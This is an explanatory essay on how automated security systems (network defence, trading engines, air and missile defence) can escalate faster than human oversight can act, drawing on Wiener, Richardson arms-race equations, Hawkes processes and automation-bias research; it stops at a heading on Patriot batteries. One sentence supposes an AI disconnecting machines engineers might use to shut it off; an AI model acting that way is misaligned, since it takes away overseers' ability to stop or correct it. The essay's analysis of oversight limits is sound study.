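# Loss of control in AI-run security systems: when automated monitoring and automated response escalate faster than people can intervene

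## What is an AI-run security system, and what would it mean to lose control of one?

An AI-run security system is software that monitors something people want to protect, rates how dangerous each thing it detects is, and acts on the rating. Different people used to do these jobs. A guard watched the screens, a supervisor judged whether the figure at the gate was a burglar, and someone else locked the doors. Organisations buy these programs because a single one can do all three jobs in a fraction of the time. The worry is that a fast response will be wrong, or will set off another system's fast response, and nobody will be able to intervene in time.

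On an office laptop, for example, a small program sends a central server a running record of which software starts, who logs in and which machines the laptop connects to. Suppose that at two in the morning a spreadsheet launches a command-line tool, the tool contacts an unfamiliar address abroad, and hundreds of files on the disk begin to change. The server compares this with known attacks and the laptop's usual activity, then produces a threat score, which is a number for how dangerous a person, device, signal or state seems. If the score is 91 out of 100 and the company has set its limit at 80, the server cuts the laptop off from the network, except for a connection to the security team, and keeps recording what the laptop and its neighbours do.

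A security loop is the cycle in which a system monitors, scores what it observes, responds, and then monitors the result, which starts the cycle again. The same cycle occurs in settings that otherwise have little in common.

| System | What it monitors | What the score expresses | How it responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trading firm's risk engine | the firm's holdings and market prices | how much the firm stands to lose | cancels orders or sells holdings |
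| A warship's air defence | radar tracks | how likely a track is to be an incoming attack | jams or fires |
| A missile warning centre | satellite and radar data | how likely a signal is to be a real launch | alerts commanders, who may order a counter-strike |

Some of these systems compute the score with a model trained on past data, and others use rules that engineers wrote by hand, sometimes decades ago. A crude rule can trigger a response as quickly as a neural network can, so the difference matters less here than it might seem. Either way, the score only measures how dangerous something looks. An accountant running an unusual macro the night before a deadline could get the same 91 as an intruder, and the result would be a false alarm, a report of a threat that does not exist.

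### Where the person stands

With a human in the loop, the server proposes cutting off the laptop, and an analyst must approve before anything happens. With a human on the loop, the server acts by itself, and the analyst can veto the action. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the individual action. The staff set the limit at 80 some months ago, and they read the log on Monday.

A security loop is closed when the system responds to a score without needing a person's approval. It is still closed with a human on the loop, because the analyst can veto a response but doesn't have to approve it. How useful the veto is depends on how many seconds the analyst has to use it.

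Organisations mix these arrangements according to what they fear most. Missile warning systems keep people in the loop, which is how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was able to judge a 1983 warning false. A warship's crew can insist on approving each shot, or switch to an automatic mode and keep only a veto, because a fast missile leaves little time for more. A trading firm that sends thousands of orders a minute cannot have people approve each one, so its staff set limits beforehand and watch the totals.

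### Losing control for ten minutes, or for good

Escalation is a sequence in which each response is stronger or wider than the one before. For example, the server might cut off one laptop, then the accounts department, then the whole building. Cutting off the whole building could be sensible if an intruder really is moving from machine to machine.

Loss of control means a period in which the people responsible cannot stop or redirect a system in time to prevent serious harm, whether or not they regain control later. Timing is the most important part of this definition. A hospital's engineers may be able to reconnect every machine with one command, but they have still lost control if they work out which command after the intensive-care monitors have gone dark.

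This definition covers events of very different severity. In the 2010 flash crash, US share indices plunged and rebounded within half an hour, whereas a missile launched from its silo on a false alarm cannot be recalled. The important difference is whether people can repair the damage afterwards. Duration is a poor guide, because both events can be over in minutes. Much public discussion of "losing control of AI" refers only to the permanent kind, but the repairable kind is also worth considering, if only because it leaves records to study.

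Three better-known dangers are related to this one. A component can break, as when a faulty sensor reports an attack on every laptop in the building. A person can misuse the system, as when an intruder steals an administrator's password and shuts the company down with its own isolation command. Or an AI can pursue aims of its own, for example by disconnecting the machines engineers might use to switch it off. Any of these could start an escalation, but the claim about security loops does not depend on them.

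To see why, suppose that the laptop held files which forty other machines fetch every minute. When it disappears from the network, they keep retrying at shorter intervals. A different vendor's product on the same network scores the burst of failed connections as an attack and isolates the forty machines, each of which has other machines depending on it. Each part of this system would pass a test on its own. The server's score of 91 was well supported, retrying a failed connection is ordinary engineering, and a burst of failed connections often is an attack.

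The sociologist Charles Perrow called mishaps of this general type "normal accidents". Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws on Perrow to make the point that complex and tightly coupled systems are prone to catastrophe even when their components appear to work as intended. In a tightly coupled system, one part's failure affects the next too quickly to be corrected. Perrow's accidents still begin with minor failures that combine in ways nobody foresaw. The claim about security loops goes a little further, because it holds that there may be no failure at all.

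### Wiener's argument from speed

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), was the first to state the speed argument clearly, in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener grants that people can in principle understand any machine they build, sooner or later. But machines act far faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished. They can still criticise it, but the criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compares this to driving, where a car may already have hit a wall by the time the driver has seen it and reacted. He concludes that human understanding has to develop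 in step with the machine's performance to avoid disaster.

Wiener argues that an off switch may not be enough, because human action is a feedback process: people steer by information about the effects of what they and their machines are doing. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand, because he gets no signal of his body's position. Likewise, an operator whose machine handles data faster than he can follow may have a working switch but not know when to use it until too late. Wiener recalls the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom will not stop fetching water. The boy might have drowned if he had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library.

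Wiener explains both points with a general cause: two controllers working on very different time scales do not work well together, whichever is faster. Push-button war alarmed him most. Nobody could train a learning machine on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of national survival.

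His evidence was weaker than his argument and came mainly from checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. These programs show that a machine can make moves its maker did not foresee, but they provide no evidence about speed, because a checkers program waits for its opponent to move and its maker can unplug it at any point in the game.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer behind the best known of those checkers programs, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argues that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people have put into a machine comes out of it, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or derived from them by the programmer's rules.

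Samuel's reply is strong against the idea of a wilful machine, and Wiener invited it by comparing machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters. But it doesn't answer the argument about speed. A program with no will of its own, like the server that cut off the laptop, can carry out its programmer's intentions exactly and still finish before the programmer has seen the results. Samuel's point does suggest a safeguard, since people who specify the rules in advance can include a rule for stopping. It is harder to say whether they can choose the right stopping point for a system that will be reacting to other people's systems.

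Two decades later, Samuel had not softened his view. *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) described Wiener's late concern with automation as an almost paranoid obsession and judged his fears "largely unjustified", given how much good computers had done. It was kinder to the calmer Wiener of 1952, who in Samuel's view could not have foreseen how fast and complex computers would become. *The Original AI Doomer*, a Pessimists Archive newsletter article about the quarrel, also counts Wiener's prophecies as failed. These verdicts are fair enough on the fear that machines would rule over people. They settle much less about rare disasters, because we would expect decades of large benefits whether or not a fast and irrevocable mistake had been possible all along.

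### The claim in five premises

Wiener mostly pictured one machine with one owner. The modern claim adds competing owners and other machines that react to the first. It rests on five premises.

1. Responses change what is monitored. Cutting off the laptop alters the very traffic that the server will score next.
2. The loop can amplify. A response can cause a larger disturbance than the one that prompted it, and the larger disturbance then calls for a larger response.
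3. The loop runs faster than human checks. Several rounds can pass before a person has understood the first.
4. Competition removes the checks. An owner who waits for approval risks losing to a rival who does not wait, so each has a reason to take people out of the loop.
5. Some results are irreversible.

Wiener had already described speed and irreversibility, warning of action "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene. He did not really describe amplification. The enchanted broom, and a factory he describes that goes on making bottles nobody will buy, do harm by continuing, and neither speeds up in response to its own output. He urged people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, but this remedy does not fully carry over, because when several loops interact, escalation can happen even if every owner has followed his advice.

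The worst outcome requires all five premises to hold of the same systems at the same time, so a case that supports one premise doesn't establish the others. Without amplification, a fast loop makes mistakes quickly, but they die away. Without speed, people have a chance to catch growing mistakes early, and without competition, owners could agree to slow down. Trading seems to fit every premise well except irreversibility, since exchanges can cancel trades and prices can recover. Nuclear warning fully meets the irreversibility premise, but people have stayed in the loop.

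### Where catalogues of AI risk put it

Two surveys from 2025 include categories that fit this danger, though neither lists it separately. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in groups of AI systems into miscoordination (the systems share a goal but fail to cooperate), conflict (their goals differ) and collusion (they cooperate where people want them to compete). It also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Military uses appear under conflict. Feedback loops appear under a risk factor called destabilising dynamics, which covers systems that adapt in response to one another, and cascading security failures appear under another, multi-agent security. An escalation between security loops would involve conflict and both of these risk factors.

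Hammond and colleagues also state the competition premise almost outright. They expect systems that act autonomously and adapt to have an advantage over those with humans in the loop, but they offer no measurements to support this forecast about adoption. More usefully, they warn that a popular remedy, making each AI system faithful to its owner, does not prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge, and that errors that are tolerable in one system can compound across a network. They concede that groups of advanced AI agents were still rare when they wrote, or confined to tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses, so much of what they catalogue is predicted rather than observed.

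Chin separates sudden loss of control, in which a single highly capable AI takes over, from gradual loss of control, which is unintentional, involves many agents and follows non-linear paths. By those traits, an escalation between security loops counts as gradual. The term describes how people come to depend on the systems, so the event itself may last only minutes. Chin cites the 2010 flash crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control because the move to automated trading had taken years, although the market collapsed in minutes.

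But Chin's scheme only partly fits AI-run security systems. Its step-by-step pathway to gradual loss of control runs from capable AI, through the displacement of human labour, to people losing their autonomy, and it doesn't include security systems. Elsewhere, Chin lists autonomous weapons alongside cyber offence as something that people, or AIs acting without them, could misuse, and treats war as a second-order effect of states racing to develop AI. Chin gives no probabilities for any of these, so the scheme helps classify the danger but not estimate its likelihood.

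Chin reports a closer match in the criteria for identifying systemic risks drafted for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They include high velocity, compounding or cascading effects, and harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, which correspond to speed, amplification and irreversibility. They don't include competition, which would keep owners from slowing their systems down even after seeing the danger.

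## How can monitoring and response drive each other upwards?

Wiener's bottle factory did harm just by continuing to run. Escalation also requires a response that makes the system's next reading worse than the last. Feedback is the effect of a system's output on its next input. Negative feedback dampens a change, as when a thermostat turns the heating off in a room that is too warm and the temperature drifts back down. Positive feedback amplifies a change. If a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a cough, the loudspeaker plays it louder, and the microphone picks it up again, until the sound builds into a howl.

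In a security loop, the same response can lower some threat scores and raise others. Isolating an infected laptop stops the attack, so the laptop's score falls, but the scores of other machines that depend on it may rise.

Such a rise dies out, despite the positive feedback, if the loop gain stays below 1. The loop gain is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance. Suppose a server cuts off ten machines, and the resulting confusion leads it to cut off five more. The gain is 0.5, so later rounds cut off two or three machines, then one, and the trouble ends at about twenty in total. If the first ten machines lead to twelve more, the gain is 1.2, and the next rounds grow to 14, 17 and 21.

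### The book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic by Peter Lawrence. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that the site listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The other new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011). By the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million.

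Eisen kept reloading the page until he worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each rule makes some commercial sense. Profnath presumably owned a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a small amount. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to buy the book elsewhere if an order came in.

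The loop gain is the product of the two factors, 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so prices grew by almost 27% a round. The figures in Eisen's post fit this closely. Two rounds from $2,198,177.95 give about $3,536,675, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57 at the end of the second day. Ten rounds from the same starting price give $23.7 million, and the price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93.

Nobody recorded the price at which the climb began. If it began at $134.97, the price bordeebook later returned to, it would have taken about 51 rounds, or some seven weeks. After the first ten rounds, the book would still have cost less than $1,500, which is expensive but might not have been noticed.

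The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that profnath eventually noticed. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97, again 1.27 times as much, so bordeebook's rule was still running. Resetting a price does not change the loop gain, and if profnath had also gone back to its old rule, the climb would have started again. Eisen points out that neither program had a built-in sanity check, such as a maximum price. The episode was harmless because nobody had to buy the book and each round took a day. It is good evidence that sensible rules can amplify each other, but it is not evidence about speed or irreversibility.

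### Two alert systems

The booksellers' prices had nothing to pull them back down. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, included such a pull in his equations for arms races:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Richardson used x and y for the armaments of two countries, but they could also represent the alert levels of two automated defence systems that watch each other. The left-hand sides are how fast the levels change. The constants k and l express how strongly each side reacts to the other, while a and b express how strongly each level falls back by itself. Richardson attributed this restraint to fatigue and expense. The terms g and h are constant pushes, which he called grievances.

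If y is fixed, x stops changing when ax = ky + g, so each extra point on y raises the resting level of x by k/a points. Similarly, each extra point on x raises the resting level of y by l/b points. An extra point on y therefore becomes (k/a) × (l/b) points after one trip round the loop. The levels settle only if this is less than one point, so stability requires ab > kl, meaning that the product of the two restraints must exceed the product of the two reactions.

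*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, derives the same condition by the standard method. The possible growth rates of a small disturbance, λ, solve the equation λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Both solutions are real, their sum is −(a + b), which is negative, and their product is ab − kl. If ab > kl, both solutions are negative and the disturbance shrinks, but if ab < kl, one is positive and the disturbance grows.

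Suppose the monitoring and response systems take turns setting their levels, each at a fixed multiple of the other's. If both multiples are 0.8, a ten-point disturbance shrinks to 6.4 points after one round and to about a tenth of a point after ten. If both are 1.1, each round multiplies the disturbance by 1.21, so ten points grow to about 67 after ten rounds.

| Loop gain | Disturbance of 1 after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
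|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 (two responses of 0.8) | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1.21 (two responses of 1.1) | 2.6 | 6.7 | 45 |
| 1.27 (the booksellers) | 3.3 | 10.8 | 116 |

The gain is the product of the two systems' responses, so the owner of one system cannot work it out from that system's settings alone. A system with a response of 1.5 is safe when paired with one whose response is 0.6, because the gain is 0.9. If the other system's response is 0.8, the gain is 1.2 and the system escalates.

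The grievances g and h do not appear in the stability condition, so two systems can escalate without any hostility between them. Suppose each system sets its level at 1.1 times the other's, minus 5, where the minus 5 represents a standing tendency to relax. If both start at 50, they stay there. If both start at 49, they gradually fall to zero, but if both start at 51, they rise without limit. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is only defensiveness.

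Richardson also tried a version in which each side reacts to the gap between the two levels, and so stops reacting once it has caught up. This version always settles. He rejected it as a description of nations because arms races do happen, but it suggests that a system designed to at most match its rival is much safer than one designed to stay ahead.

Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted the yearly increase against the total, the points lay almost on a straight line, as the equations require. But he had only four points, and he had assumed that both alliances reacted equally strongly to each other and were equally restrained. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, a review of the work that followed, adds that the same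 growth could come from inside each country, for instance from its arms industry. Most surveys of later data find only limited support for stable equations of this type. The equations seemed to fit India and Pakistan better for some decades, but they stopped fitting around the time both countries became nuclear powers.

Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments do sometimes stop to think, which may be part of why the fit is poor. A closed loop doesn't pause unless somebody builds a pause in, so the equations could suit two automatic systems better than they suited states. This is a guess until someone fits them to the records of real alert systems.

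### Old information and finite supplies

The systems described so far react to the current state, but real ones react to information that is seconds or minutes old. For example, a server might be able to isolate a machine within a second but rely on a traffic summary that it refreshes every five minutes. It may keep isolating machines for several minutes after an attack has ended, and then keep reconnecting them after the next attack has begun. Engineers call the first error overshoot, and they call repeated overshoot in both directions oscillation.

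Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, add a delay to Richardson's equations, so that each side reacts late to both the other's level and its own. They show that ab > kl no longer guarantees stability, because even a pair that meets this condition becomes unstable past a critical delay. Their critical delay is a third of the one given in a 1978 paper, so the pair can tolerate less delay than researchers had thought.

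For two identical systems, the critical delay is π/(2(a + k)). If the restraint a is 1 per minute and the reaction k is 0.8 per minute, the gain without delay is 0.64, well below 1. The critical delay is 0.87 minutes, or about 52 seconds. If the systems act on information a minute old, the two levels swing in opposite directions by growing amounts.

This happens because each system's self-restraint is delayed. Each system corrects for its level a minute ago, so it keeps climbing after it should have eased off. If each measured its own level immediately and only its information about the other were delayed, every pair with ab > kl would still settle, however long the delay. Faria and Martynyuk assume that self-restraint is delayed as much as everything else, so their conclusion that peace is impossible past a certain reaction time, even if both sides want it, is too strong as a statement about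 the world.

Delay is dangerous here because it leaves the systems acting quickly on old information. Halving both a and k, so that each system reacts more gently, doubles the delay that the pair can tolerate. Fresher data helps too. Requiring a person's approval before a system may stand down could make matters worse, because it delays the part of the response that needs to be prompt.

Delay can turn a stable loop into an unstable one. An unstable loop eventually stops growing because it saturates, meaning the response has used up everything it can draw on. For example, an office can run out of laptops to isolate, or a warship out of missiles to fire. An alert level that starts at 10 and grows by 21% a round would pass 100 in the thirteenth round, but if the scale ends at 100, it stays there. Smith notes that exponential growth in arms could in principle end in bankruptcy rather than war.

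Faria and Martynyuk find that saturation also affects what happens just past the critical delay. If hostility levels off as arsenals get large, the two sides settle into a lasting cycle of limited size. If it grows faster and faster instead, a small disturbance is enough to lead to disaster.

Saturation is a good reason to distrust any forecast of endless escalation. How reassuring it is depends on how much damage the loop can do before it reaches its limit. In a hospital, for example, a loop might stop only after it has disconnected every machine, when it has already done all the damage it could.

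### Alarms that set off alarms

Richardson's levels move smoothly, whereas alarms arrive one at a time and partly by chance. Researchers who study earthquakes, trades and other events that come in clusters often use the Hawkes process, a model in which every event raises the chance of further events for a while:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the rate of events at time t, and μ is the rate of events caused from outside the system. Each past event, at time tᵢ, adds a contribution to the sum that fades with age as φ describes. The area under φ is the branching ratio, n, which is the loop gain expressed as the average number of further events that one event directly triggers.

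One outside alarm triggers n further alarms on average, these trigger n², and so on. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of market data, gives the total as S = 1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n), provided that n is below 1. This follows because everything after the first 1 is n times S, so S = 1 + nS.

Suppose outside causes produce 20 alarms an hour. With n at 0.8, the staff see 100 an hour, 80 of them triggered by other alarms. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, show that the triggered share always equals n in this model. If n rises to 0.9, the total rises to 200 alarms an hour. At 0.95 it is 400, and at 0.99 it is 2,000. A small change in settings can therefore produce more alarms than a team can handle, even while the process is technically stable.

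The formula breaks down when n reaches 1, because the average total becomes infinite. Filimonov and Sornette explain that at exactly 1, a cascade that starts from a single event still dies out eventually. Sornette (2026) argues in *Critical Hawkes Processes with Random Fertilities* that a process at this boundary can remain statistically steady in some cases. Above 1, each cascade has some chance of growing without end.

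That chance can be small, which makes the danger easy to miss. In the standard version of the model, where the number of events that each event directly triggers follows a Poisson distribution, an n of 1.1 gives each outside alarm about an 18% chance of starting an endless cascade. There is more than a one-in-three chance that five alarms in a row will not start one, and a team that had watched all five might reasonably but wrongly conclude that its system was stable.

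The branching ratio also depends on how many systems receive each alarm. If a single alarm gives each of 40 programs a 3% chance of raising another, n is 40 × 0.03, or 1.2. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar effect among AI agents that respond to the same signals. When one seller cuts a price slightly, a large population of shopping agents may switch to that seller at once, and the seller's reaction then becomes the next signal for all of them. The paper argues that AI agents could bring fast loops of this kind to areas outside high-frequency trading, which is a forecast, though one based on sound arithmetic.

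### Why testing the parts is not enough

A program with a 3% chance of reacting to another program's alarm would pass almost any test, because the escalation depends on the number 40, which is not a property of the program. Testing in pairs can also miss the escalation. Smith mentions that three countries can be unstable together even though each pair of them is stable. For example, suppose each of three systems sets its alert level at 0.6 times the sum of the other two. Any pair alone has a loop gain of 0.36 and settles quickly. With all three connected and starting at equal levels, every step multiplies the alert level by 1.2.

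A small experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows how modest errors add up, though it tested a chain rather than a loop. They had GPT-3.5, already an old language model at the time, rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of roughly 6% of what was left each time. Someone who checked only one rewrite might well have found it acceptable.

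Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) is the best-known general account of such failures. It grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The valve appeared closed to the operators because a light in the control room showed the command sent to the valve, not its position. Someone had also left valves on a backup water supply shut after maintenance. The operators cut back the emergency cooling because their instruments misled them into thinking the reactor had too much water.

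Perrow attributes accidents like this to tight coupling combined with interactive complexity. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot follow at the time. Either property is manageable alone. For example, a problem in one department of a complex organization like a university can wait a few days, and people know what will happen if a tightly coupled system like a dam breaks. When a system has both properties, Perrow thinks that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually, however careful the staff are, and that extra safety devices may add to the complexity.

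He also argues that complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for central control and drilled obedience, and that an organisation cannot easily have both.

Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin replied by studying organisations that should have had many such accidents but had few. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers and with air traffic controllers and the staff of a nuclear power station. They called these high-reliability organisations and found that people in them train constantly, check one another's work and report small mistakes early. A carrier's crew follows rank in routine work, but when things get difficult, decisions pass to whoever knows most, and even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations. If these findings are right, organisations can resolve Perrow's dilemma.

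Perrow and his supporters answered that the group had studied successes, some of which may have been lucky, and that few organisations can spend as much on safety as a navy. Even so, the Berkeley work is a serious objection to the idea that complex and tightly coupled systems must fail often. It applies less well to interacting security loops. Aircraft land on a carrier roughly a minute apart, which gives a sailor time to spot a problem and wave one off. The crew also belongs to a single organisation, whereas two rival firms whose systems react to each other have no joint drills and nobody with the authority to stop both.

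Of Perrow's two properties, tight coupling affects how fast a disturbance spreads, and complexity affects whether anyone understands it. Loop gain determines whether the disturbance grows. A tightly coupled, complex system could still have a gain of 0.3, and its cascades would then be short.

### Measuring the gain

Apart from the booksellers' factors, the gains in these examples are invented. For a real system, somebody has to measure them. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, offer a simple way to start, which is to divide the record into windows of equal length, count the events in each, and compare the mean of the counts with their variance. The value of n is roughly 1 − √(mean/variance). If alarms arrive independently, the mean and variance are equal and n is 0. If alarms average 100 an hour with a variance of 2,500, n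 is about 0.8.

A security team could try this on its own logs in an afternoon, but it should treat the result with caution. Windows that are too short miss slow reactions and make the estimate too low. Bursts of outside causes can also look like chain reactions. An intruder who attacks thirty machines within a minute leaves much the same pattern as one alarm that set off twenty-nine others.

An average can also hide a short runaway period. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) examines records in which n is 0.65 most of the time but briefly jumps to 1.35. The usual estimation method assumes that n is constant and typically returns 0.96, while the true average over time is 0.79. The owner could not tell from either figure that the loop had run away for a while and then calmed down.

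Researchers have published estimates of feedback in several kinds of system, including financial markets. *The excess volatility puzzle explained by financial noise amplification from endogenous feedbacks* (Wehrli and Sornette, 2022) estimates that outside shocks are amplified about 5 times in share-index futures and 2 times in exchange rates. Nobody has published a figure for most security systems, so claims that their gain is above 1, or safely below it, are unsupported.

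Part of the difficulty is that when a loop joins two owners' systems, its gain is the product of the two systems' gains, and each owner can test only its own. To work out the gain of the whole loop, they would have to share their figures, which could help others exploit their systems. Once Eisen had worked out the booksellers' rules, he and the people he talked to began thinking of ways to exploit them. Similarly, an opponent who knew exactly how strongly an air-defence system reacts would know how to provoke it.

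## When is a human check too slow to count?

An owner who cannot measure a loop's gain can still rely on a person to stop the loop, provided the person is quick enough. That person has to notice that something is happening, understand it, decide what to do, and act. When the server isolates the laptop at two in the morning, the analyst on call might take a minute to wake up and notice the message. She then needs ten minutes to find out that the laptop belongs to an accountant with a deadline. Deciding takes a few seconds if she is allowed to reconnect the laptop herself, or half an hour if she has to reach a manager, and acting on the decision takes one click.

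Most people need about a quarter of a second to press a button after a light comes on, and longer if they have to choose between several buttons. Louder alarms and better screens can help people notice and act faster, but understanding what is happening usually takes much longer than either. It takes longest when the event is unfamiliar, which is also when a human check is most useful.

The time available for a person to intervene ranges from milliseconds to minutes. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a study of how faster computing affects society, Anders Sandberg notes that automated traders could trade shares in under ten milliseconds by 2010. He puts the flight time of a nuclear missile at about 30 minutes between Moscow and Washington and 5 minutes between Islamabad and Delhi.

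| Setting | Time available | What a person can do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Automated trading | microseconds to milliseconds | nothing, because even noticing takes longer |
| Network defence | seconds | notice, and perhaps click, but not investigate |
| Close-in air defence | seconds | approve or veto, if the crew has prepared for this situation |
| Missile warning | minutes | all four steps, in a hurry |

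In close-in air defence, a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds. Navies and armies therefore gave up individual approval for some shots long ago. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile system among weapons that can engage targets under set conditions without a person firing each shot. Missile warning leaves people more time to act, but less than the flight times suggest, because satellites must first detect the launch and officers must pass on the warning.

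A human check can also fail when each event is slow enough for a person to intervene, because there are too many cases to review or the person cannot see what the score is based on.

### Forty-three seconds per alert

Suppose a company's security software raises 3,000 alerts a day, and six analysts each spend six hours a day on them. That makes 2,160 minutes of work, or 43 seconds per alert. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the team can check 216 alerts, about 7% of the total. Checking all 3,000 would take 84 analysts.

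The team would sensibly start with the highest scores, but then the score determines which cases people see, and no one ever checks an intruder whose activity scores only 40. Analysts also have less time for each alert as a loop becomes less stable. If the branching ratio rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the number of alerts doubles, and each analyst has less than 22 seconds for each one.

People who confirm the same message all day also stop reading it. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, describes the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine that often halted with a poorly explained error message until the operator pressed P to proceed. Because the messages rarely meant anything, operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. One operator restarted it several times during a real malfunction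 and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

More staff would help with volume, but not if the reviewers cannot see what the score is based on. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, someone reviewing an AI-generated list of targets has no time to go through all the intercepted messages and images behind it. The reviewer can see whether the targets look like the usual kind and catch errors that are obvious to a person, but cannot tell whether the system reasoned correctly from its data.

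The article compares this with an arrangement at Microsoft that ProPublica reported in 2025. Engineers in China maintained cloud systems for the US government, and "digital escorts" in the United States entered the changes for them, often without understanding what they were entering. No AI was involved, so the problem is older than AI. The article concludes that a rubber stamp takes time and adds no safety. That is true of a pure rubber stamp, but many real reviews fall between a rubber stamp and a thorough review, and the article itself acknowledges that a quick look for obvious errors is valuable.

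### Watching a machine that is usually right

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of human supervision in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate tasks because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator still has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

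Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at monitoring a process and at taking control of it. Operators who rarely control a process by hand lose both the skill and the running sense of its state that they would need in an emergency. By the time they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the task is harder than the ones they used to practise on. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

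Watching is difficult too, as Norman Mackworth found in the 1940s when he studied why British radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed about a sixth of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. This problem affects people who wait through a long quiet night for one event, as missile warning crews do, but not analysts who handle alerts all day.

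Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer decides faster and uses more information than an operator can, the operator cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should decide whether the computer is right.

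Many people trust a computer's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on such advice more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting automated advice that deserves trust. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both in a survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

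The participants had to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten more pictures in which some features were partly or wholly hidden. They had either ten or seven seconds for each picture. After most answers, they received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

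People with the least background in AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The chance peaked at 25% among people who knew a little and fell to 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. They may be right, but the differences are modest, and it is sensible to drop a wrong answer after good advice. Many participants had good reason to accept help, since the average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing.

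Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, doing so in about 45% of trials.

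So these people were not simply accepting the advice, and training may well help. But they always gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an operator often sees the computer's label first and has no independent answer to compare it with. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not show fading attention. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it also could not test whether people fail to act when a machine raises no alarm.

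### The Patriot batteries in 2003

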